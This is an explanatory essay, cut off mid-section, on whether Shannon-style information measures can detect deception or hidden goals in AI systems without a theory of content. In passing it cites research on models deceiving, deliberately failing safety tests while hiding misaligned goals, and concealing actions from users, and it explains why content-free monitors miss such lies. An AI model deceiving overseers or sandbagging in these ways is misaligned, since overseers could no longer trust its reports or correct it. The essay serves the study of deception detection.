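# Can information measures that ignore meaning detect deception or goals in AI?

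## Information quantities, content and the properties overseers look for

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it in 1948 to work out how much information a telegraph or telephone line could carry, and statisticians, biologists and machine-learning researchers have since used its quantities. The theory measures only amounts. A weather forecast and a shopping list may carry the same number of bits, so that number cannot be used to tell them apart.

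People who oversee AI systems tend to want to know whether a system's statements or internal states misrepresent the facts, whether it is deceiving someone, and what it is trying to bring about. Shannon's quantities would be a convenient way to find out, because overseers can estimate them by counting, without understanding the system's inner workings or deciding what its words or activations mean. It is an open question whether these quantities could be enough even in principle, or whether overseers also need a theory of content, an account of what a signal or internal state represents and therefore what would make it true or false.

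The dispute is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* describes a version of it in biology. Everyone in that debate accepts Shannon's concept of information, but some theorists think that much biological talk of information relies on a richer concept, and others answer that Shannon's is richer than it looks. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) describes a similar disagreement among communications engineers. Some think Shannon's theory is enough, and others want a separate theory of semantic information alongside it.

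### Four quantities

The *surprisal* of an outcome is −log₂ of its probability, in bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit. If forecasters predict snow one day in eight, a forecast of snow has a surprisal of 3 bits.

*Entropy* is the average surprisal over all the outcomes, H = −Σ p log₂ p. If the forecast is sun half the time, cloud a quarter, rain an eighth and snow an eighth, its entropy is 1.75 bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) uses a source of four letters with these same probabilities to show that no code can represent long messages from it in fewer than 1.75 binary digits per letter on average. A code that assigns 0 to the most common letter, 10 to the next, and 110 and 111 to the other two achieves this average.

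*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X after one has learned Y. Suppose rainy and dry days are equally common and a report gets the day right 99 times in 100. The report and the weather then share 0.919 bits. Shannon's own example was a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, of which noise corrupts one in a hundred. This line transmits information at 919 bits a second. The rate is lower than the 990 digits that arrive correctly each second because the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. Counting correct digits would also give a rate of 500 bits a second for a line so noisy that its output had nothing to do with its input, since half the digits would be right by chance.

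*Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares two distributions over the same outcomes. D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) is the average extra surprisal from expecting Q when the outcomes follow P. If a gambler expects a fair coin but the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.28 bits per toss. The order of P and Q matters, so if the gambler expects the biased coin but the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.32 bits.

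### Why Shannon left meaning out

Shannon set meaning aside on the first page of "A Mathematical Theory of Communication." He acknowledged that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things in the world, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." His reason was that the designer of a telephone line does not know what people will say over it, so the line has to work for every message they might choose. For that purpose, only the possible messages and their probabilities matter.

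Some of the results look odd if you expect information to be something like knowledge. Random strings of the 26 letters and the space have the highest entropy possible for that alphabet, about 4.75 bits per character. Shannon estimated that ordinary English has roughly half that, because earlier letters make later ones easier to predict. A machine that prints the digits of π has zero entropy, because a receiver could compute the same digits without being sent them.

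Shannon showed that engineers can ignore meaning, but this leaves open whether meaning could be recovered from the probabilities. In 1950 he wrote that a single concept of information could hardly cover every use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) interprets that remark as a plea for several concepts.

### Content and misrepresentation

Smoke usually occurs with fire, and their mutual information could be measured, but smoke without fire is not a mistake in the way that a false belief or sentence is. Whether a belief is true depends on its content as well as on the world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out. The belief that today is sunny could be true while, in the same weather, the belief that today is hot might be false. To misrepresent is to have false content. Philosophers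 often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation, according to the same entry, so a reasonable test for any theory of content is whether it can explain misrepresentation.

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made the first detailed attempt to measure content in 1952. They defined the content of a sentence as the set of possible worlds it rules out, and its amount of information as −log₂ of the probability that it is true. Suppose a day can be rainy or not and windy or not, with all four combinations equally likely. "It is raining" rules out two of the four and carries 1 bit, while "It is raining and windy" rules out three and carries 2 bits. The formula is the same as the one for surprisal, but it uses the probability of what a sentence describes instead of how often people utter it.

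Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure assigns a sentence the same amount of information whether it is true or false. A contradiction even has infinite information, because it rules out every possible world. They accepted this result, since a false sentence that says a great deal was highly informative in their sense. Luciano Floridi, a later philosopher of information, disagreed and proposed that only true content should count as semantic information, but he still had to allow that falsehoods can be informative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, exactly 200 people are coming to an event, and a caterer is better off with the false report that 201 are coming than with the true report that the number is between 100 and 200. A measure of content therefore can't detect misrepresentation unless someone also checks the content against the facts.

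### What counts as deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A speaker who sincerely but wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction therefore deceives nobody, even though the statement is false. True statements can also deceive. For example, when Mary is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, she replies that he has had mononucleosis for a fortnight. This is true, but it implies that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she had a date with him last night.

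Lying differs from deceiving. A person lies by saying something they believe to be false with the intention that the hearer believe it, even if the hearer does not believe it or the statement turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive anyone about where the comrade was.

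Some philosophers allow that a person can deceive by accident, though many others reserve "mislead" for that. Intention is awkward to establish in a machine, and part of the AI literature has accordingly dropped it. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, borrow from the study of animal signals and call a signal deceptive when three conditions hold:

- the receiver's resulting action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
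- that action is a rational response to what the receiver believes;
- the receiver's belief departs from the signaller's own.

This definition is related to the philosopher Brian Skyrms's formal definition, which comes from models of signalling games. An invented citation from a model that lacks access to the real reference does not qualify as deception, and the survey classes it as hallucination. It would begin to qualify if the model produced such citations consistently, produced them more often where they benefited it more, and benefited because they changed what readers believed.

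This functional definition avoids intention, but it still uses mental vocabulary. The third condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, and according to the survey, the receiver's belief may even be true. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to say what the signaller believes and what counts as a gain for it.

By contrast, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes intention, defining deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which warns researchers against careless use of mental terms, similarly requires that the agent mislead another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of how things are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*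 (2025) holds that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead. Park and colleagues give the loosest definition in common use, which requires only that the AI systematically induce false beliefs in someone in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The AI itself need not have beliefs or goals. None of these definitions can be stated without mentioning a state that has content.

### Goals

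Every goal is aimed at something, which is its content. The most developed formal treatment is *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that a system is goal-directed towards a utility function (a rule that scores how good each outcome is) to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it optimises that function. In the paper's running example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse reliably steps towards the cheese, we can predict its steps by supposing that it wants cheese.

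Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a figure reflects only how well a formal model fits the system, not a fact about the mouse. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants it now or would accept it later, and whether its goal is the cheese or relief from hunger. Each answer corresponds to a different outcome, and the mouse's movements could fit several of them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, state that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

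The dependence on content is easiest to see when the observable facts are the same. Suppose a forecaster announces a dry day and it rains. She made an honest mistake if she believed her forecast, but she lied if she expected rain. Her words and the weather are the same in both cases, and only her belief about the weather differs. Concealed goals are similar. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals might behave just as its developers wish, or fail a safety test on purpose, when doing so serves those goals. To say what is wrong with such a system, one has to name the outcome it is working towards.

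### Three grades of measure

Measures differ in the inputs they need. Grade (a) measures need only probabilities, and renaming the outcomes doesn't change their values. Grade (b) measures also need a reference distribution for comparison. Grade (c) measures need named states of the world, labels that mark answers as true or false, or a utility function.

| Measure | What someone must supply | Grade |
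|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an agent's actions | How often it takes each action | (a) |
| Mutual information between reports and events | How often each pair occurs | (a) |
| Divergence of a model's outputs from an earlier version's | Both sets of probabilities | (b) |
| Divergence of an agent's actions from the best ones | Both sets, plus a goal that fixes which actions are best | (b) in form, (c) in substance |
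| Goal-directedness in MacDermott and colleagues | A utility function | (c) |
| Deception scores in Wu and colleagues | The correct answers | (c) |

Strictly, only grade (a) is content-free. Shannon remarked that permuting the probabilities does not change the entropy, so if a forecaster swapped the words "sun" and "snow" throughout, the reports would still have an entropy of 1.75 bits. Such a swap does not change mutual information either, so a report that is wrong 99 times in 100 has the same mutual information with the weather, 0.919 bits, as one that is right 99 times in 100.

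Measures that ignore meaning still depend on human choices about which variables to look at and how finely to divide them. Counting rain and snow as one outcome, for example, lowers the forecast's entropy from 1.75 bits to 1.5. Arghal and colleagues faced such a choice when they measured how undecided a language-model agent was about its next move. The probability the model assigns to its chosen action rises to nearly 1 once it has finished reasoning, so they instead counted how often it took each action over repeated runs.

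The classification is less clear for grade (b). Kullback-Leibler divergence does not change if one renames the outcomes in both distributions together, and in that respect it ignores meaning just as entropy does. Some reference distributions add no content. Divergence from a uniform distribution over n outcomes is log₂ n minus the entropy, and mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. But the reference can also be the behaviour of an honest speaker, or of an agent that wants cheese, in which case whoever chose it has already supplied the content.

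Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, walk through grids towards a goal square. They measured the entropy of its actions and their Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetrical version of Kullback-Leibler) from an optimal policy. Both rose as the grids got larger and more cluttered. Entropy could be calculated without knowing the goal, so it could not distinguish an agent that heads for the goal from one that walks into the same wall every time, which would have an entropy of zero. The divergence could distinguish them because the researchers had computed the optimal policy from the position of the goal square. In a further test, they left a useless key in the grid. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it, which the researchers could find only by singling out the key.

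In grade (c), the content is explicit. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 on the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, while one that always does scores 0.69. The measure uses natural logarithms, so 0.19 is equivalent to 0.28 bits, the same as the gambler's loss on the 80% coin. In this simple, symmetrical case, the score is also the mutual information between the cheese's side and the mouse's step. The utility function makes a difference when there is more than one thing to steer by. If a mouse followed a lamp that had no connection to the cheese, its steps could have as much mutual information with the lamp, but it would score zero for cheese.

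Much of the disagreement over whether information theory can detect lies or goals is about which of these grades count as information theory. If only grade (a) counts, it is easy to defend the view that it can't. The opposite view is nearly as easy to defend if truth labels and utility functions are allowed, but then it is unclear how much of the detection is due to the labels.

### Defining a property and having a symptom of it

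A quantity might define deception, so that deceiving is nothing more than having that quantity at a certain value. Or it might occur with deception often enough to be worth monitoring, as fever does with infection. People often confuse these two claims, but an objection to the first doesn't count against the second.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a program that prints two sentences, one saying whether it will trade on insider information and the other whether it will admit this to the user. The program tosses a separate coin to complete each sentence, so a quarter of the time the output reads like a confession of planned deceit. A definition based only on the output would wrongly classify this as deception, because nothing in the program selects the misleading combination for its effect on anyone. Mutual information does somewhat better, since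 it is zero between the two coins. But it can't define lying, because the mutual information between what a program did and what it reported would be one bit whether the program always told the truth or always denied it. It could still be a useful symptom. If a system had long reported its trades accurately and then began to say "no trade" every time, the mutual information would fall from one bit to zero, and an overseer would have good reason to investigate, though the cause could be either concealment or a broken log.

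Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their two scores establishes deception by itself. They gave 16 language models puzzles listing which of a set of invented people can contact which others, and asked whether a message could get from one person to another. The first score compares how often a model is right when the answer is yes with how often it is right when the answer is no, at equal difficulty. A large difference suggests a preference for one answer. The second score is the chance that the model gets a long puzzle wrong while getting a simpler, related question right in the same conversation, which suggests that it knew the right answer to the long one. They write that a high first score may come from systematic hallucination and a high second score from guessing on hard problems, but they take high values on both together as strong evidence of deception. That conclusion seems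 too strong, because a model that handled short chains of contacts well but assumed, when overloaded, that a chain was complete would score high on both without trying to mislead anyone.

Checking a symptom also takes labels. To learn that a drop in some content-free quantity goes along with deception, researchers need cases they already know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Calibrating the measure therefore depends on content, even if the formula doesn't include it. For language models, these cases are hard to get. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives two reasons: a change of context easily alters what a model believes, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. Researchers can get around the shortage by training hidden behaviour into a model, which gives them a known answer to test against.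 But Shkolnikov observes that such experiments do not establish that a model would arrive at a deceptive strategy independently. A symptom that works on planted deception may not work on deception that a model develops on its own.

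## The case that measures of quantity cannot tell a lie from the truth

Many philosophers hold that Shannon's theory measures how much information a signal carries, but not what that information is. If they are right, an overseer could measure the quantity of information in a system's messages indefinitely without learning that one of them was a lie.

The best-known statement of this view comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who wanted to explain knowledge and belief in terms of information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of his 1981 book, he argues that Shannon's quantities are averages over everything a source might send, whereas content belongs to particular messages. For example, one message might be that his grandmother has had a stroke and another that his daughter is getting married. We can average the number of bits the two messages carry,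 but not their content, and nobody could learn from the number of bits that either event had happened.

In *Computation vs. Information Processing*, Piccinini and Scarantino use two examples to show that the amount of Shannon information in a message does not depend on what it means. If "2#r %h@" is less probable than "avocado", it carries more Shannon information, although it means nothing. Similarly, choosing any one letter from a set of equally probable letters generates the same amount of information, even if each letter stands for something different.

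Measures of quantity also ignore how a signal comes about. Allen and Hauser, in *Communication and Cognition*, compare ants that follow a scent trail with rhesus monkeys that approach another monkey's food call. If the ants and the monkeys are equally likely to find food, the trail and the call are equally good channels. It makes no difference whether the listening monkey expects food, or whether the caller was announcing a find or just crying out in excitement. This matters for deception because a lie and a slip of the tongue may also differ only in what produced them. Allen and Hauser report that in 1983 the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted the distinction between Shannon information and semantic information, and thought that nobody had yet described the semantic kind precisely. They thought that nobody had done so ten years later either.

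In the blog post *An Information Taxonomy*, Piccinini borrows a comparison from Dretske. Shannon's measure is like the size of a bucket, which limits how much the bucket can hold but doesn't show what is in it. One reader imagined an iPod filled only with falsehoods, which could still hold more information than someone else's flash drive. Another reader, Eric Thomson, replied that one can send lies and information at the same time, but Shannon's theory measures only the information.

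These examples make the view plausible, and a short proof removes much of the remaining hope that a cleverer measure of quantity would do better.

### Renaming the messages

Suppose a variable X has outcomes x with probabilities p(x), and a rule f gives each outcome a unique new name. The outcome f(x) occurs exactly when x occurs, so it has the same probability. The entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) depends only on the probabilities, and their order doesn't affect the sum, so H(f(X)) = H(X).

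For mutual information, write the definition as a sum over pairs of outcomes:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Let f rename the outcomes of X, and let g rename those of Y. Then f(x) occurs exactly when x does, and g(y) occurs exactly when y does, so the three probabilities in each term of the mutual information sum stay the same, and I(f(X);g(Y)) = I(X;Y).

The argument applies to any measure that depends only on the probabilities, whatever its formula. This includes conditional entropy, measures applied to long sequences of messages or to any number of variables, and measures that nobody has invented yet.

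The proof bears on lying because swapping the words in a set of truths can turn them into lies. Suppose a woman answers "no" whenever the truth is yes, and "yes" whenever the truth is no. Her answers would be honest if her community used "no" to mean yes and "yes" to mean no. They are lies because of the code, the rule that fixes which message stands for which state of the world. A content-free quantity that was high for liars and low for everyone else would have to be high for this woman and low for an honest speaker whose answers differ from hers only by a swap of the two words. The proof shows that the two values are equal, so no such quantity can exist.

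An overseer deciding whether to trust an AI's report can't take the code for granted as Shannon's engineers could. They chose the code themselves and built it into both ends of the line.

### What a reporter's errors do to the figures

Let S be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 for tails or 1 for heads, and let M be a reporter's message about it, also 0 or 1. S and M share 1 bit of information whether the reporter always tells the truth or always gives the opposite answer, because either kind of report removes all of a listener's uncertainty about the coin.

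If the reporter is wrong 10% of the time, equally often for heads and for tails, the uncertainty that remains after a report is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If the reporter is wrong 90% of the time, the two terms swap places and the mutual information is the same. As the error rate rises from zero, the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0 at 50%, where the reports are unrelated to the coin, then rises back to 1 bit at 100%, where every report is false.

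A listener who knows that the reporter is wrong 90% of the time can use the 0.531 bits by reversing every report, and will then be right 90% of the time. Someone who takes the reports at face value will be misled by most of them. Mutual information measures what is available to the first listener, whom the reporter cannot fool.

Dretske's complaint was about averages, but a measure defined for single reports can also fail to distinguish true reports from false ones. One such measure is log₂ [p(s|m)/p(s)], which is how far a report m raises or lowers the probability of the state s that actually obtained. For the reporter who is wrong 10% of the time, each true report scores log₂ (0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and each false one scores log₂ (0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. For the reporter who is wrong 90% of the time, the scores are reversed, with false reports scoring 0.85 and true ones −2.32. A negative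 score therefore marks a report that is unusual for that reporter, whether it is true or false.

### A mistaken reporter and a lying one

So far, the reporters have differed in how often their reports are true. Lying also depends on what the speaker believes, so let B be the reporter's belief about the coin. An honest reporter always reports what she believes, but her beliefs are wrong 10% of the time. A lying reporter always knows how the coin landed, but on a random 10% of occasions he reports the opposite.

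In both cases, the coin and the report are both heads 45% of the time and both tails 45% of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 5% of the time. The joint distribution of S and M is therefore the same, and so is any quantity computed from it. This result is stronger than the renaming proof in one respect, because it also applies to measures that use labels. A fact-checker who understood every word of the reports and had a complete record of the coin would find both reporters 90% accurate and could not tell them apart from this evidence.

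Adding the belief changes this. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between each pair of variables for six reporters.

| Reporter | Coin and report | Belief and report | Coin and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, always honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong beliefs 10% of the time, always honest | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Well informed, lies 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Well informed and honest, but a faulty line reverses 10% of reports | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 |
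| Well informed, always lies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong beliefs 10% of the time, always lies | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 |

Belief and report share 1 bit of information for the honest but mistaken reporter, but only 0.531 bits for the occasional liar. A content-free measure therefore succeeds in telling the two apart. We need to know that B is the belief and see that the liar's reports do not always follow it, but we can do this without knowing which value of B is the belief that the coin landed heads.

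The success doesn't extend to the other rows. A reporter who always lies has the same three figures as one who is always honest, because his reports are always the opposite of his beliefs and so depend on them just as completely. Someone who lies now and then has the same figures as an honest person with a faulty telephone. Here the full distribution of coin, belief and report is also the same, so even labels for all three variables would not help. To call the mismatches lies, we would also need to know that the reporter intended them, or at least that they brought some benefit.

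Identifying which variable is the belief also takes some knowledge. Imagine a reporter with two internal variables, U and V. U always matches the coin, V matches U nine times in ten, and the report always matches V. If U is what her eyes register and V is what she comes to believe, she is honest but sometimes mistaken. If U is her belief and V is the statement she has decided to make, she lies one time in ten. Both descriptions have the same probabilities and the same causal order, from coin to U to V to report, so an overseer could record everything that happened inside her and still not know whether she was lying.

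Further behaviour might settle it. If she bets her own money on the coin and her bets follow U, U looks like the belief. But this inference requires assuming that she wants to win, which is an assumption about her goals. An overseer of a language model has to make the same kind of choice among a very large number of internal variables, few of which have an obvious interpretation.

### The argument from error

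Perhaps a theory of content could come from the probabilities, by letting a signal mean whatever it reliably goes with. Dretske thought something like this was possible. He denied that Shannon's averages had any content, but held that the conditional probabilities behind them determine "how much, and indirectly what, information" a signal carries. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. (He also allowed for what the receiver already knows.) A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

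He had several reasons for insisting on certainty. One was that information should survive copying. Suppose a signal needed a probability of only 0.9 to carry information. A message sent through two links, each 91% reliable, could then meet the standard at each link but fail it from end to end. Another reason was that information should be able to give someone knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who draws a ball without looking does not know that it is red.

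It follows that information cannot be false, and Dretske accepted this. He wrote that misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. This makes his definition awkward for detecting lies, as the coin reporters show. When the reporter who always lies says "heads", the coin is certain to be tails, so on Dretske's definition the report carries the information that it is tails, which is the opposite of what the report means. When a reporter who is wrong 10% of the time says "heads", the report carries no information about how the coin landed, even when it is true.

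Certainty also depends on what one takes for granted. A gauge with a broken spring might read anything. Dretske's answer was that some background conditions must be treated as fixed before anyone can calculate the probabilities, and he admitted that the choice of which to fix is partly pragmatic. This matters for testimony, because someone must decide whether to consider the possibility of a lie before calculating how much information a report contains. A speaker's reports are full of information if her honesty is treated as fixed, but they may contain none if it is open to question.

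Other philosophers wanted to drop the requirement of certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, thought the requirement was a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Scarantino and Piccinini, in *Information without truth*, reject the idea that information has to be true. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation and information*, describe theories on which smoke carries information about fire because it raises the probability of fire, so it can carry that information even when there is no fire.

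That allows for misleading signals, but a signal can mislead without being false. Piccinini and Scarantino call information that can be false *non-natural information*. A signal carries it by standing for something, whether or not the two are reliably correlated. In an example they take from the philosopher Paul Grice, three rings of the bell on a bus mean that the bus is full, even when the driver has miscounted. The rings get their meaning from a convention, which leaves the question of what could give meaning to a state inside a brain or a machine, where no one has agreed on one.

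If a state means whatever it correlates with, it can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this well-known difficulty to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state occurs in someone's brain whenever she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow in the dark. We would naturally say that the state means *horse* and that she mistook the cow for one. But if the state means whatever it correlates with, it means *horse or cow in the dark*, so she was right about the cow. She would also be right about anything else that set the state off. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the mistakes become extra items in an "or" list.

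Measuring the strength of the correlation makes the difficulty worse. Suppose she sees horses and cows equally often, and one cow in ten is in the dark. The state then shares 0.76 bits with whether the animal is a horse, but 0.99 bits with whether it is a horse or a cow in the dark, which is the state's entire entropy. A rule that assigned each state the content it shared the most information with would therefore assign this one *horse or cow in the dark* instead of *horse*, and her mistakes would no longer count as mistakes. The rule also could not choose between that content and its negation, since by the renaming proof both share the same 0.99 bits with the state.

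Correlation can also be too coarse when there are no errors. Allen and Hauser give the example of monkey chow, a manufactured food. Any signal that guarantees the presence of chow also guarantees the presence of something manufactured, but a monkey that knows chow is present presumably doesn't have the concept of an artefact. Dretske discussed a similar case of a child learning to recognise water. Every sample of water contains oxygen, so every signal that carries information about water also carries information about oxygen. He answered that one can test the child on things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust. The test works because it adds cases where oxygen is present without water, but someone has to think of those cases first.

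Philosophers have tried several ways to explain why a state that means *horse* doesn't also mean *cow* when cows sometimes set it off. One is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it then becomes hard to say why a state means *dog* and not *dog in good light*. Fodor proposed that the errors depend on the correct uses, but not the other way round. On this view, cows would not set off the state if horses didn't, but horses would still set it off if cows didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on semantic information, he ended up treating meaning and information as different things. Dretske turned to learning. Suppose a child learns to recognise birds and then calls an aeroplane a bird. Her belief is false because the aeroplane sets off a state that developed to carry information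 about birds. This is an early form of the view that content depends on function.

None of these solutions has won general agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they keep running into the same problem. When they try to separate the causes that fix content from other causes, they tend to rely on meaning without saying so. All of them add something to the correlations, which is the point that matters for the standard view. Even Dretske, who wanted to explain the mind in terms of information, could explain false belief only by adding a history of learning.

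### How far the proof reaches

The renaming proof shows that no grade (a) measure can define lying, but it doesn't rule these measures out as symptoms of lying. Suppose a reporter makes a thousand reports of coin flips, the first five hundred true and the rest false. Within each half, the coin and the report share 1 bit of information. Over the whole record they share none, because the coin landed heads and tails equally often when the report was heads. An overseer who compared these figures could tell that something had changed, and could find where by trying different dividing points, without knowing what any report meant. But the overseer couldn't tell from the figures which half was false, because a reporter who lied five hundred times and then told the truth would produce the same ones.

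Divergence from a reference distribution can distinguish someone who always tells the truth from someone who always lies. Suppose the reference is an honest reporter who is wrong 10% of the time. The truth-teller's reports diverge from it by 0.15 bits and the liar's by 3.32 bits. The liar's divergence is larger because the reference already pairs the message "heads" with heads. But no reference distribution over the coin and the report could separate the mistaken reporter from the occasional liar, because both have the same joint distribution of those two variables.

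The proof also doesn't establish how much an overseer has to add. For the coin, it is very little. If the reporter is either always truthful or always lying, one look at the coin shows which. If the reporter is wrong either 10% or 90% of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand, one look gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the majority of three looks gives it 97% of the time. A language with 26 signals for 26 states has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible codes, but 25 checked examples, each for a different signal, are enough to identify the right one if the reporter always uses the same code. A handful of examples would be enough for the coin, which somewhat weakens the standard view. Dretske and the others show that quantities need something added to them, and they tend to conclude that a theory of content is missing.

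Some critics would even deny that anything is missing. Isaac (2018) calls it "lore" that Shannon's theory has no means of analysing content, and others have argued that the probabilities already contain the content. The renaming proof limits what they can mean by this. Swapping two messages changes a full table of probabilities with labelled rows and columns, so the table can hold differences that every content-free number computed from it leaves out.

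Beliefs are harder to check than coins. To find out which value of B is the belief that the coin landed heads, an overseer needs cases where she already knows what the reporter believes. She could show him the coin in good light and assume that he believes what he sees. That is reasonable to assume about a person, and it gives her labelled examples, but it is an assumption about his beliefs that she did not get from the statistics. If he has both a U and a V, she may not even know which of them she has labelled, because in good light his perception, his belief and his intended statement might all agree.

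## The case that content is already in the probabilities

The renaming proof applies to single numbers computed from a table of probabilities. A few philosophers reply that nobody should have expected content to be a single number. On their view, the table already shows which states of the world each signal makes more likely, and that is what the signal means.

### From codebreaking to a list of numbers

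Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, traces this idea to Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Alan Turing and his colleagues developed much of the same mathematics as Shannon, independently and in secret. Shannon wanted to transmit any message, whereas Turing wanted to work out what a string of apparently random letters meant and how the Germans had set their machines that day. To do this, he needed to know how strongly the string supported one possibility over another.

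The measure that Isaac takes from Turing's colleague I. J. Good is the same log ratio that scored single reports in the coin example. For a hypothesis h and some evidence e, it is:

I(e:h) = log₂ P(h|e) − log₂ P(h)

Suppose a machine setting has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and an intercepted fragment raises it to 1 in 100. The fragment then carries 3.3 bits in favour of that setting. If another fragment raises the probability to 1 in 10, it adds a further 3.3 bits. Evidence against a setting has a negative value. (Good's "weight of evidence" is strictly a close relative of this quantity that uses odds instead of probabilities.)

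In his 2010 book *Signals*, Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal's content is the full list of these numbers, one for each state of the world. This list is the signal's *informational content vector*. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* explains it using vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Suppose an eagle, a leopard, a snake and no predator are equally likely, and a call changes their probabilities to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The call's vector is then ⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩.

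For the reporter who is wrong about a fair coin 10% of the time, "heads" has the vector ⟨+0.85, −2.32⟩ and "tails" has ⟨−2.32, +0.85⟩. Earlier, +0.85 was the score for her true reports and −2.32 the score for her false ones, but here every report has both numbers, however the coin landed. The vector shows which side of the coin the report favours. This is lost when the numbers are averaged, with a weight of 0.9 on +0.85 and 0.1 on −2.32, to give the mutual information of 0.531 bits. For a reporter who is wrong 90% of the time, "heads" has the vector ⟨−2.32, +0.85⟩, so the vectors distinguish two reporters with the same mutual information.

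This is consistent with the renaming proof, because someone has to label the vector's entries "heads" and "tails", which makes the vector a grade (c) measure. However, only the states of the world need labels, since a record of tosses and reports then shows which word goes with which side.

### Whether the list is a meaning

For Isaac, a semantics must assign each signal one formal object that captures everything the signal conveys and that we can evaluate. The vector does this. Isaac defends treating a list of numbers as a meaning by pointing out that other theories identify meanings with sets of abstract elements, which philosophers then interpret as possible worlds. We can likewise interpret the numbers as changes in probability.

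Meaning also has a direction, since the word "dog" refers to dogs but dogs don't refer to the word. Mutual information is the same in both directions. Isaac argues that the vector has the right direction, because smoke has a vector but the vector is only a change in probabilities and doesn't mean smoke. This seems a weak kind of direction. Smoke multiplies the probability of fire by as much as fire multiplies the probability of smoke, so fire has a vector too, with the same number in the entry for smoke. Isaac accepts that every event carries content about the events it correlates with. He thinks organisms divide events into signs and things signified, according to what they can perceive and what they need to know. For example, someone who sees flames through the window of a fire door may take the fire as a sign of smoke and cover her face before going in.

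Vectors resemble meanings in some ways. Dark clouds and low pressure both make rain more likely, so their vectors are close together. But negation doesn't work as it does in logic. If a die lands on two, the number is certainly even, which gives a value of +1 bit. If it doesn't land on two, the probability of an even number falls only from 1/2 to 2/5, which gives −0.32 bits. Nor can the vector of two events together be worked out from their separate vectors by any general rule. Isaac considers it chauvinistic to insist that every semantics have such rules, but their absence is a serious gap for language, because people understand sentences they have never heard before, and a new sentence has no record of correlations to calculate a vector from.

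### Word meanings from word counts

Isaac also offers experimental evidence. Bullinaria and Levy's 2007 paper, *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics*, counted which words appeared near which others in about 90 million words of British English. It gave each word a vector with an entry for every other word, showing how much more or less often that other word appeared nearby than its overall frequency would predict. The formula is the same as Skyrms's, with neighbouring words in place of states of the world.

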